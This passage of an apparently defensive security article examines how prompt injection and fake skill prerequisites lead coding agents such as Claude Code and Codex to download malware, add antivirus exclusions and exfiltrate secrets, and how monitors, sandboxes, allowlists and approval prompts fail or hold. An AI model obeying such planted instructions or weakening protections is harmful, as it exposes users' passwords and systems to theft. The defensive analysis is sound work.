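In Microsoft's example, a coding agent fetches a documentation page with hidden instructions to read a local file of secrets and send the contents to an outside address. This is easier to detect than the calendar tool case because a documentation page has no good reason to contain such instructions. A fake prerequisite is often in plain view and reads like any other setup step, so a detector trained on hidden commands might not flag it.

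Microsoft doesn't explain how Defender decides whether text is malicious. If Defender uses a language model, text that deceives the agent might deceive the monitor too, as happened when the AI Now Institute's researchers asked two models to look for prompt injections in their attack. A monitor does have an advantage over the agent, because its only task is to judge the text.

Microsoft's documentation of the feature gives examples of the kind of attack that Defender is meant to block, but no detection rate or false-alarm rate. *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* recorded Defender's program starting but didn't trigger a block, and it warns readers not to treat the recording as proof of detection. Microsoft also publishes a demonstration prompt that administrators can use to check their setup, but blocking a known prompt is weak evidence of how Defender would handle an unfamiliar one.

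Figures for competing products may also take time to appear. Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture* is a directory of 24 products that monitor agents. When it was last updated, on 23 November 2026, it listed lab results as "pending" for products from several companies, including Cisco and CrowdStrike.

Even a low false-alarm rate could cause trouble, because a monitor makes so many checks. The coding sessions that Khan and K S examined averaged about 457 tool executions and 52 exchanges with the user. With one check for each prompt and two for each tool execution, an average session would need:

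52 + (2 × 457) = 966 checks

If Defender wrongly flagged one harmless item in 1,000, there would be about one false alarm per session. To average one false alarm in every 100 sessions, it could wrongly flag no more than about one item in 97,000. These sessions were long, so a user with shorter ones would see fewer false alarms. In block mode, each false alarm would interrupt somebody's work. An organisation with too many would probably keep the feature in audit mode, where it doesn't stop attacks.

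## Limits that hold whatever the agent has been told

Skill scanners and runtime monitors can stop only the attacks they detect. Other controls restrict what a program can change, contact or start, and they work the same way whether or not someone has deceived the agent.

A hypothetical setup task shows where each control would intervene. A user asks an agent to set up a skill that turns photographed receipts into a spreadsheet. The skill lists a fake prerequisite called a scanner helper, and the agent follows the instructions completely. If nothing intervenes, five things happen:

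- The agent downloads the helper from an unfamiliar server.
- The agent weakens a protection. On a Windows PC it adds an antivirus exclusion for the helper's folder, and on a Mac it removes the quarantine attribute.
- The agent starts the helper.
- The helper copies the user's saved passwords and browser sessions and uploads them.
- The helper adds itself to the programs that start at login.

### Tamper protection and managed exclusions

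Tamper protection is on by default in Windows. According to Microsoft's *Prevent changes to security settings with Tamper Protection*, an administrator can change Defender's main settings by hand in the Windows Security app, but other apps can't. So an agent that tries to turn off real-time scanning from the command line should fail, even if its user has approved a UAC prompt.

Microsoft states that tamper protection covers exclusions only if Intune, its device management service, is the sole tool managing the PC and a setting called Disable Local Admin Merge is on. Under these conditions, Defender ignores exclusions that other processes add. The agent in the receipts task could run its command, but Defender would keep scanning the helper's folder, though the scan would still have to recognise the helper as malware.

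On an unmanaged PC, the exclusion takes effect once the user approves the UAC prompt, so the default setting doesn't prevent the change TrojanPony made.

Administrators who need to change a protected setting can use troubleshooting mode, which temporarily turns off tamper protection on one PC. When the mode ends, Windows restores the protected settings to the values the organisation chose, even if an administrator forgot to undo a change.

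Microsoft lists stopping Defender's processes and changing its files and settings among the actions that tamper protection blocks. The list doesn't include altering AMSI in another program's memory, as the DeepSeek-Claw loader did inside GoToMeeting. Defender for Endpoint has an alert for possible AMSI tampering, so an organisation using it might still have found out about that attack.

### What a standard account prevents

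By default, standard Windows users can't add, change or remove Defender exclusions, according to NVISO's *Can we block the addition of local Microsoft Defender Antivirus exclusions?* (2022). On a standard account, UAC requires an administrator's password instead of a click. The exclusion in the receipts task would fail unless somebody entered that password.

A separate administrator account works best in a company where only the IT department knows its password. At home, the same person usually knows both passwords and may enter the administrator password halfway through an installation. The separate account still gives them a clearer sign that the helper is trying to change the system.

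A standard account wouldn't stop the rest of the attack. The agent could remove the quarantine attribute from a file its user owns and start the helper, which could then read that user's saved data. Atomic Stealer's fake password box would still work on a Mac, although a standard user's password wouldn't give the malware administrator rights.

Developers often keep administrator rights because they install drivers, system tools and package managers. Some companies grant these rights for a few tasks and then find that the rights also apply to everything else.

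### Gatekeeper on managed Macs

According to Apple, an organisation can set its Macs to accept only apps from the App Store, or only those and apps from identified developers. But Swif, a company that sells device management software, says users can still press "Open Anyway" in System Settings to make an exception unless the organisation turns on a second setting that disables overrides. In Hexnode's *Block local admins from bypassing Gatekeeper on macOS* (2026), a customer describes this problem with employees who had administrator rights.

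Apple's *SystemPolicyManaged* still describes the second setting in terms of the Finder's contextual menu, which stopped working as an override in macOS 15. Swif says the setting also covers "Open Anyway". Because the descriptions differ, administrators should test the setting on their organisation's version of macOS.

Neither setting would stop the receipts attack. Both restrict what a user can do after Gatekeeper blocks an app, and Gatekeeper wouldn't block a helper that has no quarantine attribute. The settings would help if the agent told the user to download the helper in a browser and open it by hand.

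### Application allowlisting

An application allowlist is a list of the only programs that may start. The software that enforces it checks each program just before launch, usually by its hash or its developer's signature. The check doesn't use the quarantine attribute, so removing the attribute makes no difference. A Defender exclusion doesn't help the attacker either, because it affects only scanning. In the receipts task, the agent could download the helper and weaken the protection, but the helper wouldn't start, so it couldn't steal anything.

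On Windows, organisations can enforce a list of allowed programs with Windows Defender Application Control, which Microsoft now calls App Control for Business. On Macs they usually add a separate tool, such as Santa, which North Pole Security maintains. Some device management products offer only a blocklist, which stops just the programs an administrator has named, so it wouldn't stop a new helper program.

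An allowlist controls which programs start but not what an approved program does. If Python or Node.js is on the list, a malicious script can run inside it, as the function-color package could have done. DeepSeek-Claw started a genuine copy of GoToMeeting, so a rule that accepts everything from GoToMeeting's developer would have allowed it. Windows can also apply the list to libraries, which could have blocked the attackers' library.

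Allowlists are hard to use on programmers' computers because newly compiled programs aren't on the list. A company may exempt the folders where developers build software, which are also where their agents work. Microsoft provides an audit mode that records what a policy would have blocked, so administrators can estimate the disruption before enforcing the policy.

Owners of personal PCs can use a simpler option, Smart App Control. This Windows 11 feature blocks any program that has no valid signature and that Microsoft's service doesn't recognise as safe. It would probably stop a new, unsigned helper program.

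### Sandboxes in coding agents

A sandbox limits the agent's command and every process that the command starts, including a downloaded script. Claude Code and Codex have quite different defaults, according to Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| Works directly on Windows | No, only inside Microsoft's Linux subsystem | Yes |
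| Where commands can write | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The project folder, temporary folders and any folders the user adds |
| What commands can read | Almost everything the user can | Almost everything the user can |
| Network | Asks about each new domain | Off unless the user allows it |

Suppose the receipts task runs in Claude Code on a Mac, with the sandbox and ordinary prompts on. The download makes Claude Code ask the user to approve the unfamiliar domain, and a refusal ends the attack. If the user agrees, the helper runs inside the sandbox. It can't set itself to start at login, because the folder for login programs is outside the project. It also can't control Finder the way Atomic Stealer did, because the sandbox blocks the messages Mac apps use to control each other.

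The helper can still read many of the user's files, and Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to protect. The user's approval of the domain lasts for the rest of the session, so if the attackers receive stolen files on the server that supplied the helper, the approval for the download also covers the upload. Users can protect files outside the project with a setting that blocks reading them.

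Codex needed a different design on Windows, which has no ready-made sandbox for this kind of work. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, describes how OpenAI built one:

- Codex creates two extra local accounts, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing connections from one of them.
- Commands run under one of these accounts with a restricted token, a Windows object that defines what a process may do.
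- A command can change a file only if both the account and the sandbox have permission to write there.

An earlier prototype didn't need administrator rights, but it limited network access through settings that a hostile program could ignore. The final version needs those rights once, during setup. It should block the Defender exclusion in the receipts task, since the restricted command doesn't have permission to change Defender's settings.

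Sandboxes also interfere with ordinary work. According to Anthropic's documentation, Docker, most database clients and some logins that open a browser fail inside the sandbox. For several of these, the documentation suggests running the tool outside the sandbox, where the tool has the user's full access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, Wiesen writes, users had to approve nearly every command or let all of them run without restrictions.

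Claude Code can also propose rerunning a failed command outside the sandbox. It normally asks the user first, but if the user has already created a rule that allows the command, that rule also covers the retry. If the user has turned prompts off, the retry runs without approval. Users can disable these retries, and should if they rely on the sandbox to contain an attack.

Organisations can require Claude Code's sandbox and forbid retrying commands outside it. But developers can still exempt commands in their own settings, because Anthropic doesn't give administrators a way to lock the list of exemptions. OpenAI says it requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox and controls which destinations Codex can contact.

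### A separate machine without stored credentials

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's own tools for reading and editing files. A container, a virtual machine or a spare computer can isolate the whole agent. A virtual machine gives stronger separation than a container because it has its own kernel, while a container shares the host system's.

Every step of the receipts attack might succeed on a separate machine, but the helper wouldn't find the user's browser sessions or saved passwords there. heise online's *39C3* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger similarly recommends using isolated containers and keeping credentials for other systems off developers' machines.

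Some credentials usually remain because the agent needs its own login, and OpenAI warns that a malicious project can steal Codex's credentials from inside a container. To reduce this risk, Anthropic's cloud service keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and gives the session a more limited credential. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while it installs dependencies and removes them before the agent starts work. A malicious dependency could presumably still read them during installation.

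Isolation is inconvenient when the agent has to publish code, update a live website or use an account where its user is already logged in. People then copy an access key onto the isolated machine or connect their home folder to it, and malware there can reach whatever they have added. Malware can also change the project's code and attack the user's main computer if they later run that code on it.

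The table shows what each control would do in the receipts task and whether it is available to somebody whose computer no organisation manages.

| Control | What it stops in the receipts task | On an unmanaged personal computer |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper protection | The exclusion, if Intune manages the PC as Microsoft requires | On by default, but doesn't protect exclusions |
| Standard account | The exclusion, unless somebody enters an administrator's password | Available |
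| Restricted Gatekeeper overrides | Nothing, because the helper has no quarantine attribute | The owner can install Apple's profile by hand |
| Application allowlist | The start of the helper | Smart App Control on Windows 11; a separate tool on a Mac |
| Agent's sandbox | The download, if the user refuses the domain; otherwise the login entry | Available, though Claude Code users must turn it on |
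| Separate machine | The theft of passwords kept on the main computer | Available |

For an individual, the separate machine gives the best protection against an infostealer, because it doesn't require anybody to identify the helper or refuse a prompt. A standard account is easier to set up, but it protects the system's settings much better than it protects the user's passwords.

### What a person can judge from an approval prompt

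An approval prompt leaves the decision to the user, who can check which program the agent wants to run, which address it will contact and whether the action seems related to the task. But the user usually can't tell what a downloaded script contains or what led the agent to propose the action. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

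*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information. Prompts showed commands instead of their effects on files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a project's setup script also approves whatever the script contains.

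In the receipts task, an experienced user might refuse a command that openly adds an antivirus exclusion, but refusing would make no difference if the helper added the exclusion itself.

Users also approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably safe, so this figure doesn't show how often people miss a dangerous one. To measure that, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

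The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most prompts with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, but it can only block those it identifies as dangerous. The AI Now Institute's attack succeeded against Claude Code in this kind of mode.

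Programmers describe themselves as more careful than these results suggest. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. The two studies involved different people, but self-reports probably overstate how much attention prompts get. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 of 16 people used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts.

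Asking users to write rules in advance may not solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent activity. Those who could write rules set most of them to "ask", which meant they were still prompted to decide. Their rules stopped fewer actions that went beyond the task than either individual approval or automated review did.

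Users might pay more attention to approval prompts if they saw fewer of them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Attention doesn't fully explain the difference, because a plan is also easier to disagree with for ordinary reasons. A sandbox can also remove many routine prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts when sandboxed commands run without approval.

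### Taking the decision outside the agent

A request to weaken a protection deserves different treatment from a request to run a test, because the protection can stay weakened after the task ends and leave the computer exposed to other programs. If the agent has followed a malicious skill, the reason it gives for the request may be the attacker's. An agent that can edit its own settings may also remove its approval step.

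A person should therefore make the decision outside the agent's session. On a personal computer, the user can check the software developer's documentation and, if the exception is necessary, make the change in Windows Security or System Settings. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed already worked this way and would probably change system settings personally rather than let an agent do it. In a company, an administrator can approve an exception centrally and remove it later.

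Requiring the user to make the change by hand isn't enough if the agent supplies the instructions. GhostLoader's dialog told users how to give Terminal more access, and a deceived agent could similarly tell them how to add an antivirus exclusion. Some agents can also control the mouse and keyboard, which might let them open the settings themselves. The user needs a source of information other than the agent, and a company needs a rule that the agent's user can't override.

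### 1Password's recommendations

In February 2026, Meller advised people not to run OpenClaw on a company device. He said anyone who still wanted to experiment should use an isolated machine with no access to company systems and no saved credentials. He also recommended that developers of agent software block shell commands by default, restrict access to browsers and password stores, and make permissions specific, temporary and easy to revoke.

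Meller's closing argument is that every agent needs its own identity and that software should manage its access to credentials. This suits 1Password, which sells access-management products. That commercial interest is less of a reason to doubt the advice to use an isolated machine, because Rehberger gives similar advice and it doesn't require anything 1Password sells. A separate identity would address a real weakness, since agents normally act under their user's account, but it wouldn't stop malware from stealing files the agent is allowed to read.

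### After a suspected compromise

If an agent has run an unfamiliar prerequisite, its user should treat the computer as compromised without waiting for symptoms. An infostealer can finish stealing data in minutes and leave the computer running normally.

The user should first disconnect the computer from the network, which interrupts uploads and remote control. In a company, they should contact the security team before restarting or cleaning anything, because a restart would destroy any evidence of changes to AMSI and ETW. The team will also want the agent's conversation history and the skill or instruction file.

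The next steps should be done on a different, clean device, because malware on the original one could capture the new credentials. The user should sign out of every active session on important accounts, starting with email, since it can often be used to reset the other accounts' passwords. Changing passwords isn't enough, because some services keep existing sessions active afterward.

The user can then replace every credential the malware could have reached, even without evidence that it took them. These include saved passwords, SSH keys, cloud keys, developer tokens and the agent's own login. The owner of a cryptocurrency wallet can't cancel its key, so they have to move the funds to a new wallet. Meller also recommends reviewing recent sign-ins to email, code hosting, cloud and administration accounts. An unfamiliar sign-in may mean the attacker has created another account or key, which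 would survive a password change.

Before anyone uses the computer again, an investigator should check its antivirus exclusions, programs that run at login, scheduled tasks and agent settings. Reinstalling the operating system is safer than trying to find every change. The user should check the agent's old skills and settings before restoring them from a backup, because they may contain the instructions that caused the infection.
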